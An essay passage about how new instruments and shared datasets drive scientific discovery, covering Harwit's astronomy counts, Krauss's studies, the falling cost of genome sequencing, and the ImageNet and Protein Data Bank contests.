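Harwit listed 43 cosmic phenomena, from stars and planets, known in antiquity, to discoveries of the 1970s such as gamma-ray bursts. He chose phenomena that get prominent treatment in textbooks, conferences and review articles, without using a strict definition, and thought most astronomers would draw up a similar list. He dated each one to the first unambiguous report, even if someone had detected an example earlier without seeing that it was unusual. Unlike Dyson's informal count, his gives a date for every entry, which others can check.

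*Physicists and astronomy*, Harwit's summary of the book, reports that most of the discoveries made between 1954 and 1979 came within five years of the needed technique first reaching astronomy. None came from an instrument more than 25 years old. Harwit concluded that a new instrument soon stops revealing new phenomena and becomes an everyday tool for studying known ones. To find more new phenomena with it, astronomers usually have to make it many times sharper or more sensitive. For example, radio telescopes that could make out details about an arcsecond across (1/3600 of a degree) helped astronomers find quasars in the early 1960s. Astronomers had to see detail a thousand times finer to show, in 1971, that parts of some quasars seem to fly apart faster than light.

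Before 1954, people trained outside astronomy made half of the discoveries. After the Second World War, physicists made about two-thirds of the major observational discoveries, although they were less than a third of the astronomical workforce. Many of these physicists used equipment that the military had developed, such as radar.

The discoverers were also often looking for something else. Karl Jansky was studying interference on radio telephone calls in 1931 when he picked up radio waves from the Milky Way. Satellites that the US military launched to detect secret nuclear tests were the first to record gamma-ray bursts. William Huggins did intend to study a nebula when he pointed a spectroscope, which splits light into its colours, at one in 1864, but he expected a band of colours like a star's and saw a single line. He suspected a fault in the instrument. The light was coming from glowing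 gas, not from the swarms of stars that astronomers had suspected nebulae to be for over a century.

Harwit was struck by how quickly discoveries followed new instruments, though it didn't surprise him that X-ray stars had to wait for X-ray telescopes. But by the dates in his table, only 14 of the 43 discoveries fall between 1954 and 1979, which is a small basis for a rule. Astronomers were also opening up X-ray, gamma-ray and infrared astronomy in those years, so many of their instruments were new. New instruments would therefore have made many of the discoveries even if they were no better at finding things than old ones. A fairer test would compare discoveries per hour of observing.

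Later history mostly fits Harwit's view. NASA's *Historical Perspective* estimates that astronomers could add about twenty phenomena to his 43. *The Road to Precision Cosmology* (2022) also supports his view. Around 1970, astronomers still relied on photographic plates that captured about 1% of incoming light. Wide-field electronic cameras and fast computers later let them find supernovae in batches, and measurements of these exploding stars showed that the expansion of the universe is speeding up.

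However, Harwit counted new phenomena, and explaining them could take far longer. Almost twenty years after quasars were discovered, he wrote that astronomers still had no good explanation for them. But theorists had conceived of neutron stars about four decades before anyone observed a pulsar, which is a spinning neutron star. So the list is good evidence that instruments give a field new questions, which is the first half of the feedback loop, but much weaker evidence that answers follow.

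### Krauss's count across the sciences

In *Redefining the scientific method*, Alexander Krauss (2024) of the London School of Economics extended this kind of count to 761 major discoveries from all of science. They are all 533 that won a Nobel Prize in science from 1901 to 2022, and 228 others from seven books that list the hundred greatest scientists and their discoveries. He used the main publication on each discovery to record how the scientists had made it. Observation played a part in 94% of them, hypothesis testing in 81%, and experiments in 75%. All of them used what he calls a sophisticated method or instrument, and he concludes that discovery is impossible without one.

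His definition makes that result almost inevitable, because it counts anything external that extends our senses or our thinking as a tool, including mathematics and statistics. Statistics alone accounts for 62% of the discoveries, and even Roger Penrose's mathematical proof about black holes counts as a discovery made with a tool. It is hard to think of a modern discovery that this definition would exclude, and if every discovery involves tools, tool use cannot explain why some fields make more discoveries than others.

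Krauss (2025), in *New scientific fields are triggered by powerful new methods*, traces more than 350 scientific fields to a new method or tool. But in about a quarter of these cases the field is defined by the tool, as with laser physics and X-ray crystallography, so it could not have existed before the tool did.

*Discovery tools* (Krauss, 2026) counts 149 of the 533 Nobel discoveries, or 28%, as new methods or tools themselves. An unsigned AcademicJobs summary of another Krauss paper reports that the discoverers used a tool they had made themselves in 25% of discoveries and one made by somebody else in 47%. If that is right, nearly half of these discoveries depended on a tool reaching people who did not build it. Public money for shared tools is meant to make that happen more often, but the 47% also includes tools bought commercially, such as a microscope from a catalogue.

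The same summary includes a version of Harwit's finding about speed. The average gap between tool and discovery was 30 years in the nineteenth century, while 51% of discoveries since 1975 came within four years of the tool. These gaps depend heavily on which tool gets the credit. A biologist might make a discovery using a centrifuge, a statistical test and a three-year-old microscope technique. The gap is three years if the microscope technique gets the credit and about a century if the centrifuge does. Scientists now use more tools at once and upgrade them more often, so the newest tool used in a discovery will usually be recent, whether or not it mattered to the result.

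*Discovery tools* also traces the origins of ten of the most productive tools, including the electron microscope, the particle accelerator and PCR. Most of the inventors were trying to overcome a limit in an existing tool. Theodor Svedberg built the ultracentrifuge because he could not learn enough about small particles with the ultramicroscope. Arne Tiselius then developed electrophoresis, which separates molecules with an electric field, to overcome the limits of the ultracentrifuge. So the feedback loop can run from one tool to the next without a new theory.

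Krauss estimates that the first version of each of the ten tools cost under $10,000 in 2025 prices. Ernest Lawrence's first working accelerator cost about $25 in 1929, or $467 today. These figures cover parts and materials but not the salaries of people such as Charles Townes, who was a professor at Columbia when he built the maser, the forerunner of the laser. They also cover only the prototypes. Lawrence's larger machines soon cost a hundred times as much, and modern accelerators cost billions. This suggests that inventing a tool may take little more than a capable person with some freedom and a workbench, and that the large sums go to turning the prototype into something a whole field can use. Krauss wants funders to set up dedicated "methods labs", but the ten inventors mostly worked alone, and few were prominent at the time.

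Krauss also finds less luck than Harwit did. In *Predictable serendipity* (2026), he counts a reported moment of serendipity in about one in six major discoveries. Part of the difference must come from what they counted, since Krauss includes theories and inventions, which people rarely stumble on. He argues that whoever first used the right tool would have made even the lucky discoveries. That seems fair for Jansky, since anyone with a sensitive enough antenna would eventually have picked up radio waves from the Milky Way.

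### Instruments that found nothing

Both counts start from successful discoveries and trace them back to instruments. A funder, however, has to estimate the chance that an instrument not yet built will lead to a discovery. Suppose that over fifty years funders pay for 20 new kinds of instrument, and 10 of them lead to a major discovery within five years. If they had paid for 1,000 and 10 had succeeded, a historian listing the discoveries would still find ten, each made soon after a new instrument. But the funders' odds would have been one in a hundred instead of one in two.

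Such failures do happen. In the 1960s the physicist Joseph Weber built large aluminium cylinders that were supposed to ring when a gravitational wave passed through. He announced detections in 1969, other groups built similar detectors and found nothing, and physicists did not detect a gravitational wave until 2015, with a completely different kind of instrument. Weber's cylinders were a new technique from an outsider, just the sort of thing Harwit's findings favour, but they have no place in a list of discoveries. (They did persuade other physicists that the search was worth making, so even this failure was not a total loss.)

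The counts also don't separate the effect of a tool from the effect of the person who brought it. When a physicist came to astronomy with a new detector and found something within two years, the most important factor may have been the detector, the physicist's training, or the physicist's lack of fixed ideas about what was in the sky. If it was the physicist rather than the detector, a fellowship for physicists might have helped as much as a telescope.

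### From private instruments to shared ones

Harwit's evidence complicates the case for shared infrastructure. Many of his discoverers had built their own instruments and had sole use of them, so they could tell an instrument fault from a real signal. In 1965, for instance, Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson found about three degrees more noise in their Bell Labs antenna than they could explain. Engineers there had recorded a similar excess in 1961 and 1963. Penzias and Wilson knew their equipment well enough to look for a cause outside it, and the noise turned out to be radiation left over from the Big Bang. Harwit doubted that visitors to a national observatory, who seldom get to know its equipment that well, would make discoveries like this.

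Later discoveries in radio astronomy contradict him. Wilkinson, Kellermann and colleagues, in *The Exploration of the Unknown*, list 17 key discoveries made with radio telescopes, 11 of which were not a direct result of theory. Special-purpose instruments dominated for the first thirty years, but large general-purpose telescopes have made most of the discoveries since. Many radio sources are so faint that only a big dish or array can detect them, and small groups can't afford one. Wilkinson and colleagues chose the 17 as illustrations while arguing for the Square Kilometre Array, an enormous shared radio telescope, so the sample is not impartial. *Big and Small* (2010) finds the same trend towards large facilities in ten discoveries that won Nobel Prizes, using its author's own rating of their scale. Smaller telescopes can still make important discoveries with visible light. *Investing for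 Discovery and Sustainability in Astronomy in the 2020s* (2019) includes the example of the Kuiper Belt, a ring of icy bodies beyond Neptune, which David Jewitt and Jane Luu discovered with an 88-inch telescope in Hawaii.

The Hubble Space Telescope is the best-known shared instrument. Its planners wanted to measure the expansion of the universe, study distant galaxies and map the gas between them. Hubble did all this, and *From Cosmic Birth to Living Earths* (2015) points out that astronomers also used it to detect the atmospheres of planets around other stars, which no planner had imagined. The teams that request observations have exclusive use of them for a period, and then the data go into a public archive. Since the mid-2000s, papers based on archived data have outnumbered papers by the original teams. The archive has therefore produced a lot of extra science for little extra cost. But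 its share of papers would tend to rise even if the reuse were fairly routine, because the archive grows every year while the hours available for new observations do not.

The Sloan Digital Sky Survey, which began in 2000, went further and made open data its main product. It used a modest 2.5-metre telescope in New Mexico to map about a third of the sky, and astronomers have used its data in more than 10,000 papers. The survey also produced a counterexample to Harwit's worry. In 2007 Hanny van Arkel, a Dutch schoolteacher who was sorting Sloan galaxies as an online volunteer, asked about a strange glowing blob in one image. It was a huge cloud of gas, lit by a quasar that had since faded. She had never used the telescope, though professionals needed other instruments to work out what she had found.

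The Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile will photograph the southern sky every few nights for ten years. By the time it released its first images in June 2025, it had found 2,104 new asteroids in about ten hours of observing. Under Harwit's rules, none of these count as discoveries, because his list already includes asteroids, first discovered in 1801. If his five-year pattern holds, Rubin should find a new kind of object by about 2030.

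### How astronomers choose the next telescope

Telescopes like Rubin cost too much for each group to have its own, so astronomers must agree on which to build. In the United States they do this through the decadal survey, which the National Academies have run about every ten years since the 1960s. Astronomers send in short papers on the most important questions and the instruments that might answer them. Panels of astronomers compare the proposals, and a main committee turns the results into a short list of priorities. NASA, the National Science Foundation and Congress don't have to follow the list, but they take it seriously, partly because astronomers whose projects lost usually support it in public. The 2010 survey ranked Rubin first among large ground-based projects.

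The process has weaknesses. The 2001 survey ranked the James Webb Space Telescope first, at an estimated cost of about $1 billion, but the telescope cost around $10 billion. Later surveys have used independent cost estimates. A committee of established astronomers may also overlook people outside the field. Harwit complained that the survey for the 1970s discussed how many astronomy students to train but had no plan for attracting more physicists, who were making most of the discoveries.

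That same survey gave top priority to the Very Large Array, a group of radio dishes in New Mexico. Wilkinson and colleagues report that in its first ten years, astronomers spent only a quarter of its observing time on the main aims of the original funding proposal. Yet it became one of the most productive telescopes ever built. So astronomers only had to agree that a sharper and more sensitive radio telescope would be worth having, and did not need to agree on the right questions or even guess them correctly.

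Astronomers could do that because they already agreed on what a telescope measures. Some of Galileo's contemporaries doubted that the moons he saw were real, but astronomers had settled such doubts centuries before they began to share large observatories. Harwit called astronomy "quite immature" by Kuhn's standards because its theories rarely predict what observers will find, but its theory of instruments, borrowed from physics, is very mature. Astronomers could argue for twenty years about what a quasar is without anyone doubting that the radio waves were real.

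Interpretability has no comparable theory of its instruments. A researcher who finds an odd feature with a sparse autoencoder often can't tell whether it belongs to the model or the autoencoder. A decadal survey for alignment would therefore have to rank instruments while researchers still disagreed about what the readings meant.

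## The Human Genome Project and the fall in sequencing costs

The biologists who planned the Human Genome Project agreed even more completely than astronomers do on what to measure. A human genome is a string of about three billion chemical letters (the bases A, C, G and T), and the project's goal was to list them in order with no more than one error in 10,000. Governments and the Wellcome Trust, a British charity, paid for the work. Anyone could use the results, whereas Celera, a private rival, restricted access to its data. People who want more public spending on research tools often cite the project and the later fall in sequencing costs.

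Participants in a 1985 workshop expected the Human Genome Project to cost about $100 million, while a 1988 National Research Council report proposed spending $200 million a year for 15 years, or $3 billion. Wetterstrand and LoTempio (2026), in *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve*, report that the project finished two years early, in 2003, and cost $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars. Reading the human DNA itself accounted for only about a sixth of that, with roughly $300 million for a working draft and another $150 million to finish it. The budget also covered better methods, maps of the chromosomes, and practice on smaller genomes such as those of yeast and the fruit fly, so the project was largely a programme for building tools.

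### How the machines read DNA

The Human Genome Project used a method that the British biochemist Frederick Sanger published in 1977. *The Invention of Next-Generation Sequencing* (Tsai, 2024) describes the steps. Technicians make many copies of a short stretch of DNA and add an enzyme that builds a matching strand, one letter at a time. They supply ordinary letters and a few altered ones, which carry a coloured dye and stop the strand from growing. The enzyme picks up altered letters at random, so some strands stop at each possible position. A machine then sorts the strands by length and reads the colour at the end of each. If the shortest strand ends in the colour for G, the next in the colour for A and the next in the colour for T, the sequence begins GAT.

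Each reaction yields about 500 letters, and a computer joins the pieces where they overlap. A single reading of a letter may have a 1% chance of being wrong. Reading every part of the genome about six times and comparing the results brings the error rate down to about one in 10,000.

Sanger's method is slow because every piece of DNA needs its own reaction and sorting. Later "massively parallel" machines read huge numbers of pieces at once. In the version sold by Illumina, the American company that now dominates the market, technicians cut the DNA into fragments and fix them to a surface. An enzyme copies each fragment in place to form a small cluster of identical strands. The machine then washes dyed letters over the surface. Each letter carries a chemical block, so each strand takes up exactly one. A camera photographs the surface, and the colour of each cluster shows which letter it just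 added. The machine removes the dye and the block, then repeats the process for the next letter. After 100 rounds it has read 100 letters from every cluster, and there can be billions of clusters.

However, pieces of 75 to 150 letters are much harder to join than pieces of 500. Researchers usually match the short pieces to a sequence that someone has already assembled, much as people use the picture on the box to do a jigsaw. The Human Genome Project produced that sequence for human DNA, so today's cheap genomes depend on that expensive project.

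### Three speeds of decline

The National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI), which led much of the American work, collected regular cost reports from the sequencing centres it funded. *Technological Change Driving Scientific Questions* (Felsenfeld and Wetterstrand, 2026) gives these costs from 2001 to 2022, which fall into three periods.

| Period | Cost per genome at start | Cost per genome at end | Time to halve |
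|---|---|---|---|
| September 2001 to October 2007 | $95.3 million | $7.1 million | about 20 months |
| October 2007 to October 2011 | $7.1 million | $7,743 | about 5 months |
| October 2011 to May 2022 | $7,743 | $525 | about 33 months |

(The figure of $562 that sometimes appears for May 2022 belongs to August 2021.)

In the first period the cost of sequencing fell by a factor of 13.3, which is 3.7 halvings in 73 months, or one about every 20 months. In the second it fell by a factor of 923, which is 9.9 halvings in 48 months, or one about every 5 months. By Moore's law, a rule of thumb, the cost of computing halves about every two years. Sequencing costs fell only slightly faster than computing costs before 2007 and have fallen more slowly since 2011, so sequencing's reputation for beating Moore's law comes almost entirely from the four years in between.

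The genome prices in the series are also estimates. NHGRI's centres spent much of the period on other species and on parts of genomes, so the institute calculated what a whole human genome would have cost from the price of a million letters. Until late 2007 it assumed that the centres would read each genome six times. From April 2008 it assumed 30 times, because short pieces need more overlap. The price per letter therefore fell even faster than the price per genome, halving about every four months between 2007 and 2011.

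The drop in sequencing costs looks more sudden than it was, because NHGRI did not include massively parallel machines in its cost data until January 2008, although the first went on sale in 2005. The data also leave out the cost of assembling the genome and working out what it means, which is often the harder part.

Vendors' prices are lower still. *Our contribution to sequencing and genomics*, from the British research funding agency UKRI, gives a figure of $200 per genome for one of Illumina's newest machines, and in 2026 a vendor announced a price of $100. These figures aren't comparable with NHGRI's. Complete Genomics' *The Race to Affordable Next-Generation Sequencing Costs* explains that the "$1,000 genome" the industry advertised covered only the chemicals, while NHGRI also counts labour, administration and a share of the price of the machine. The gap can be large. In 2006 Solexa,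 the company that developed Illumina's method, launched a machine that it said could sequence a person's genome for about $100,000, a level the NHGRI series did not reach until 2009.

### Paying for rivals to a near-monopoly

When the project ended, most sequencing used automated Sanger machines, and Applied Biosystems had a near-monopoly on them. The genome centres had helped create this near-monopoly. In 1998, according to Limn's *The Genomic Open*, the Sanger Centre near Cambridge bought 30 of the company's new machines at $300,000 each, and Eric Lander, who ran one of the largest American centres, bought 125. The company sold a billion dollars' worth the following year.

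*Cultivating DNA Sequencing Technology After the Human Genome Project* (Schloss, Gibbs and colleagues, 2020) describes the other ways to read DNA as older ideas that nobody had fully developed. A 1985 patent, for example, proposed reading DNA by watching an enzyme copy it. The Swedish biochemist Pål Nyrén had the same idea in 1986, then needed about ten years to produce a workable design. The field was short of the money and people needed to turn such ideas into working machines.

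NHGRI began funding work on cheaper sequencing in 2004. Over ten years it awarded about $230 million to 97 groups in universities and companies, an average of roughly $2.4 million each. The programme cost little more than the institute had spent on its sequencing centres in 2002 alone. It aimed to make sequencing a hundred times cheaper within five years and another hundred times cheaper five years after that, which would bring the cost of sequencing a genome down to about $1,000.

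In *Genome Technology Development Grants for the Human Genome Project and Beyond* (2026), Jeffery Schloss, who ran the awards, explains how they worked. NHGRI spread its money across methods with very different chances of success. Some groups were shrinking and automating Sanger sequencing, which was fairly safe. Others wanted to read a strand of DNA as it passed through a tiny hole called a nanopore, an approach that might never have worked. Each group had milestones to meet. Grant holders also had to meet every year and share results, even though some were competitors. NHGRI still has this rule for its technology grants, and it warns in its current guidance that it may stop funding groups that do not share information openly.

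Just over half of the lead investigators who won new grants under the programme had never held a research grant from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), NHGRI's parent agency. Many came from physics, chemistry or engineering. Harwit's history of astronomy gives some reason to recruit such outsiders, but Schloss saw a risk that they would build something clever that no biologist needed. Staff therefore encouraged them to find a biologist who could name an important experiment that the new method would make possible. Funders of tools in other fields could easily do the same.

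The institute also had to change how it judged applications. NIH reviewers were used to projects that tested a hypothesis, and some thought laboratories should develop technology on the side, not with a dedicated grant. So the NIH had set up a separate review panel during the genome project. Without one, the undersupply of tools that economists predict might have continued even with money available.

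The programme did well against its own goals. The cost of sequencing a genome fell from $18.5 million in October 2004 to about $70,000 five years later, a bigger drop than the hundredfold the institute had asked for. The second goal, a $1,000 genome, took longer. NHGRI's figure was still around $5,000 in 2014 and first fell below $1,000 in February 2019.

Many of the companies the programme supported did not last. Helicos, which grew out of research that NHGRI had funded since 1997, started selling a machine that read single molecules in 2008 and was bankrupt by 2012. 454 Life Sciences released the first massively parallel machine, but Roche bought the company and later closed it. Some methods took longer but succeeded. NHGRI first funded nanopore sequencing in 1995, and the first commercial machine appeared 20 years later. A funder that backs dozens of methods should expect most to fail,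 so the failures are only weak evidence against the programme. A stronger objection to giving it credit is that the most successful method started elsewhere.

### Where Solexa came from

In the mid-1990s two Cambridge chemists, Shankar Balasubramanian and David Klenerman, were studying the enzyme that copies DNA, with a basic research grant from a British public funder, the Biotechnology and Biological Sciences Research Council. They wanted to see the enzyme add a single letter to a DNA strand, but kept missing the moment. In August 1997, at a pub called the Panton Arms, they and two colleagues decided to watch many molecules at once so that they would catch at least one. They then realized that this would also let them read all the molecules' sequences, and calculated that the method could be up to 100,000 times better than existing ones.

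Balasubramanian offered the idea to researchers on the Human Genome Project, but they had little use for a technology that did not exist yet, so the chemists went to investors instead. According to the University of Cambridge's *Innovations in Genome Sequencing*, the venture capital firm Abingworth invested £600,000 in 1998, alongside seed money from the university, and another £3 million by 2000. A 2001 round raised a further £12 million.

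The machine still didn't work. A single molecule gave off too little light for the camera to identify its colour reliably, and the strands kept falling over. The solution came from Manteia, a Swiss company that could grow each molecule into a bright cluster but could not produce complete sequences. Pascal Mayer had developed the technique at a drug company's research institute in Geneva. Manteia's investors had lost interest, and in 2004 it sold the patents to Solexa and Lynx, an American company that Solexa soon merged with. Solexa's former chief executive has said the project would have failed without the patents. Illumina bought Solexa in 2007 for about $650 million.

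A public grant to study an enzyme paid for the research that led to the idea, and nobody was trying to build a sequencer at the time. Private money then paid for most of the development. Technology Networks' *DNA Sequencing Pioneer Named BBSRC Innovator of the Year 2010* quotes Balasubramanian as saying that "none of this would have happened" without the BBSRC. He was accepting a prize from the BBSRC when he said this, but other accounts agree about what the grant paid for.

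NHGRI's supporters can cite Salisbury, a journalist who interviewed Schloss in 2014 and wrote that the institute had put some money into every sequencer on the market. NHGRI paid some of the developers, and in other cases it paid laboratories that got early access to a machine and worked out how to improve it. Such improvements matter, since Illumina enormously increased the output of its machines after it bought Solexa. But Solexa had its idea, its investors and much of its chemistry before the 2004 awards began, so the awards can't explain why the method exists.

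The genome project probably did more for Solexa than the awards did. It supplied the reference sequence that made short pieces useful. It also left behind large sequencing centres with trained staff and more DNA to read, and investors could see that these centres would want a faster machine. By the end of 2007, research institutes had installed more than 200 of Solexa's machines. NHGRI's centres were also starting to use two other massively parallel machines, so costs would probably have fallen even if Solexa had failed, though perhaps not as fast.

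The graph of sequencing costs is therefore weak evidence for any particular way of funding tools. Supporters of public tool programmes, basic research and venture capital can each point to what their preferred kind of funding contributed to the fall.

### Whether genomics was an immature field

Biologists had known the structure of DNA since 1953 and had been able to sequence it since 1977. They knew roughly how many letters the human genome contained and could measure a sequencing machine's error rate. Sequencing was therefore a mature field, in which researchers agreed on the question, the method and the standard of success.

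This agreement made new machines easy to test. In February 2005 Solexa used its prototype to read the genome of a small virus, phi X174. Sanger had sequenced the virus in the 1970s, so Solexa's result could be checked against a known sequence. It was more than 99.9% accurate.

It was much less clear what biologists would learn from the sequence. Some dismissed the project as collecting data without a hypothesis. Felsenfeld and Wetterstrand, who work at NHGRI, recall someone claiming that such projects would make students "stupid" because the students would gather data and never analyse it. They also say the project's leaders did not ask most of the questions in the 2001 paper on the draft sequence until they had a draft. Individual scientists had been pursuing those questions separately, and the project brought these scientists together near the end.

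Felsenfeld and Wetterstrand describe what looks like a feedback loop. Once sequencing a genome cost tens of millions of dollars rather than billions, an international project called HapMap could compare parts of the genome in more than 250 people. It showed that people inherit genetic differences in blocks, so finding one difference lets a researcher predict others nearby. Companies used this to make cheap chips that test for common differences. With the chips, researchers could compare large numbers of people with and without a disease, and they found that common differences only partly explained who became ill. That gave them a reason to look for rarer ones by sequencing whole genomes, which became affordable as the price approached $1,000.

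Falling prices also led biologists to compare species. For example, they could compare animals with their closest single-celled relatives to look for the genes that let single-celled organisms evolve into animals. Earlier researchers could study only a few genes at a time, so the fall in price made new kinds of experiments possible. Felsenfeld and Wetterstrand admit, though, that many of the questions were refined versions of old ones, and that population geneticists had worked on human variation for decades.

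Open access to the sequencing machines also helped. From 2003 NHGRI paid its centres for general sequencing capacity rather than for one project at a time, because it expected the best proposals to come from people who had important questions but no data and no experience of large-scale sequencing. Outside scientists advised on which proposals to accept, and the centres sequenced the genomes for more than 250 of these projects.

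Genomics, like astronomy, therefore had a mature instrument before researchers understood well what it would find. The genomics case is good evidence that a shared tool can lead to new questions in that situation, but it provides little support for building large tools in a field where researchers don't yet agree on what those tools measure.

### What medicine gained

The hope of improving medicine was a major reason for the genome project, and many scientists expected doctors to one day sequence their patients' genomes routinely. The medical benefits so far have been very uneven.

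Sequencing has worked best for rare diseases caused by a fault in a single gene. Such a fault shows up in nearly everyone with the disease and almost never in their healthy relatives, so researchers need only a few families to find it. From 2010 they made this cheaper by reading only the small part of the genome that codes for proteins. Sequencing can now be fast enough to help a child who is already in hospital. According to the University of Cambridge, a team of American doctors set a record by taking 20 hours and 10 minutes to read the genomes of a child and both parents and identify the error behind the child's illness.

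Cancer patients have also benefited. By comparing tumours with healthy tissue from the same people, researchers have found nearly 300 genes that help drive cancer when mutated. Doctors increasingly sequence a patient's tumour to choose a drug likely to work against it. Cheap sequencing also let health authorities track new variants of the virus that causes COVID-19 as they spread, a use the genome project's planners did not have in mind.

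Progress on common illnesses such as heart disease, diabetes and schizophrenia has been much slower. Researchers have found more than 70,000 links between genetic differences and human traits, including diseases. But dozens or hundreds of genes may contribute to one disease, in different combinations in different people, and most of these genetic differences raise the risk only slightly. The great majority also lie outside the parts of the genome that code for proteins, so it is hard to tell which gene they affect. Researchers have concentrated on a small share of human genes, even though the full list is public. Cheaper sequencing would reveal more links, but researchers are now short of ways to explain them.

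Because the cheap machines read DNA in short pieces, they could barely detect many large rearrangements, in which long stretches of DNA are missing, repeated or moved. These rearrangements are involved in some diseases, including many cancers, and have turned out to matter out of proportion to their number. Researchers could detect them with the old methods in 2004, but at a prohibitive price. Newer machines that read long pieces can also find them, but Felsenfeld and Wetterstrand put the price of a high-quality genome made this way at about $20,000, roughly 40 times the last figure on NHGRI's graph.

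## ImageNet and the Protein Data Bank: shared datasets with a common test

Anyone could download the human genome, but biologists had no agreed way to score competing interpretations of it. Two other public datasets, ImageNet (labelled photographs) and the Protein Data Bank (the shapes of proteins), each became the basis of a regular contest with a hidden test. In both contests, a neural network eventually beat its rivals by a margin that startled the organizers.

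### How Li's team built ImageNet

The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li started ImageNet after she joined Princeton in January 2007. She had already built a set of 9,000 images in 101 categories, which other researchers were using to compare their programs. With ImageNet, she wanted to cover almost every kind of object people can name. Most of her colleagues were working on better algorithms. A mentor told her she had taken the idea "way too far", according to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*.

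Li took her categories from WordNet, an older Princeton database that groups English words by meaning. It lists German shepherds under dogs and dogs under mammals, and it separates river banks from financial banks. Her team searched for each category's words on several search engines, in several languages, and collected about 10,000 candidate images per category. Most of the images were useless, and for mammals only about a quarter showed the right animal.

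People therefore had to check them. Li (2010), in *crowdsourcing, benchmarking & other cool things*, gives the calculation that nearly ended the project. Having three people check each of 10,000 images in each of 40,000 categories, at two images a second, would take 600 million seconds of work, or 19 years without a break. The team turned to Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for small payments. ImageNet had no images in July 2008 and 11 million by April 2010. Li and Deng (2017), in *Where have we been?*, count 49,000 workers from 167 countries.

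Workers made mistakes, so the team had several people vote on each image. At least ten people first voted on a sample from each category, which showed how many votes the rest would need (Deng, Dong and colleagues, 2009, *ImageNet*). A few votes were enough for "cat", while "Burmese cat" might take five. When other people checked a sample of the finished categories, 99.7% of the images were in the right category. By 2014 ImageNet had 14.2 million images in 21,841 categories.

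A later project gives an idea of what the labelling cost. *Neglected Free Lunch* (2023) reports that relabelling the 1.28 million training images from the ImageNet contest cost $24,365 in December 2021, or about 0.4 cents each time a paid worker looked at an image. At that rate, showing 14 million images to three people each would cost about $160,000, and probably several times more with the rejected candidates included. That is very little next to the genome project, but Li writes that ImageNet kept her laboratory "on the knife-edge of our finances" for two years. The 2009 paper thanks the National Science Foundation, Google, Intel, Microsoft and Yahoo for grants to Li and her colleague Kai Li. Li has said that all her applications for federal grants for ImageNet itself failed, as one would expect from economists' account of undersupplied tools.

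### The competition

ImageNet attracted little attention at first, so in 2010 Li and her colleagues started a yearly contest. They modelled it on PASCAL VOC, a smaller contest with 20 categories. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the rules. Every team could train its program on the same 1.2 million labelled images in 1,000 categories. The program then had to label at least 100,000 new images, whose correct labels only the organizers had. It could make five guesses per image, because a photograph labelled "strawberry" might also show an apple. The error rate was the share of images for which all five guesses were wrong.

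The winning error rates up to 2014 come from Russakovsky and colleagues, and the later ones from *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026).

| Year | Winner | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC | 28.2% |
| 2011 | XRCE | 25.8% |
| 2012 | AlexNet | 16.4% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7% |
| 2015 | ResNet | 3.57% |
| 2017 | SENet | 2.25% |

Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton built AlexNet at the University of Toronto. The runner-up in 2012 had an error rate of 26.2%, slightly worse than the previous year's winner. Interest in the contest had been fading, with eleven teams in 2010, four in 2011 and six in 2012. In 2013 there were 24 teams, and the vast majority used networks of the same type as AlexNet.

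The common claim that ResNet beat humans in 2015 is based on the error rate of one person, who had practised on 500 images and got 5.1% wrong. A second person, who had practised on 100, got 12.0% wrong. The organizers retired this part of the contest after 2017, when programs had little room left to improve.

### What the data, the chips and the old ideas each contributed

AlexNet's design was mostly old. It was a convolutional network, which detects small patterns such as edges anywhere in an image and combines them into larger ones. Yann LeCun had developed such networks about 20 years earlier, and by the mid-1990s banks were using them to read cheques. AlexNet had eight layers and 60 million adjustable numbers, or parameters, compared with seven layers and 60,000 parameters in a network LeCun described in 1998. It also used a new technique called dropout, which switches off random parts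 of the network during training so that it doesn't depend too heavily on any one part.

The Toronto team needed much more computing power to train a network a thousand times larger. Nvidia had designed its graphics processors for video games, but in 2006 it announced CUDA, a platform that let programmers use them for other calculations. Two of these processors trained AlexNet hundreds of times faster than an ordinary chip could have. The team also needed far more images, since a network that large can memorize a few thousand photographs without learning what a dog looks like.

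The 2010 and 2011 winners had the same kind of training data but used other methods, and the error rate fell by only 2.4 points between them, so the data alone were not enough. LeCun's design had also been available for years without winning over the field. It is harder to tell how much ImageNet sped up the adoption of neural networks. In 2009 Hinton's group had used Nvidia's processors to train a network to recognize speech, with surprisingly good results. Neural networks would probably have caught on without ImageNet, perhaps a few years later and in speech first. *Academic competitions* (2023) similarly concludes that the contest was a catalyst and a solid test bed for the new methods, not their source.

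ImageNet is therefore a better example of a dataset reviving an old idea that most researchers had given up on than of new data giving a field new ideas. In the model of ideas and experiments, it returned a stale idea to the stock.

Li and Deng, two of ImageNet's builders, list the return of neural networks among its "unexpected outcomes". They had put a lot of effort into the WordNet hierarchy, but few researchers used it, and most trained their networks on only about 1 million of the 15 million images.

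### The Protein Data Bank and CASP

A worker can label a photograph in about a second, but a laboratory may need years to find the shape of one protein. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds, and its shape largely determines what it does. Researchers usually work out the shape by crystallizing the protein and scattering X-rays off it.

The Protein Data Bank opened in 1971 with seven structures and had nearly 200,000 by 2022, according to *Protein Data Bank*. Some researchers used to share their structures only on request, or not at all. *Structural biology data archiving* describes how attitudes shifted until researchers had to deposit a structure when they published it. It also cites an estimate that storing a structure permanently costs about 1% of what it cost to determine.

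*Continuous mutual improvement of macromolecular structure models in the PDB* estimates that determining a structure costs about $70,000 with efficient methods, and that redoing the roughly 90,000 structures then in the Protein Data Bank would cost $1 billion to $10 billion. *RCSB Protein Data Bank* gives a later estimate of more than $13 billion for the whole archive. Thousands of laboratories spent this money over fifty years to answer their own questions, and no funder ever chose to spend that much on a dataset for predicting structures. The archive made the laboratories' results available to everyone for a small extra cost.

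John Moult and others founded the contest later, in 1994. It is called CASP, the Critical Assessment of Protein Structure Prediction, and has run every two years since. *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* explains how it works. The organizers find protein structures that laboratories have just solved, or are about to solve, but have not released. Teams get only the order of each protein's amino acids and usually have three weeks to predict its shape.

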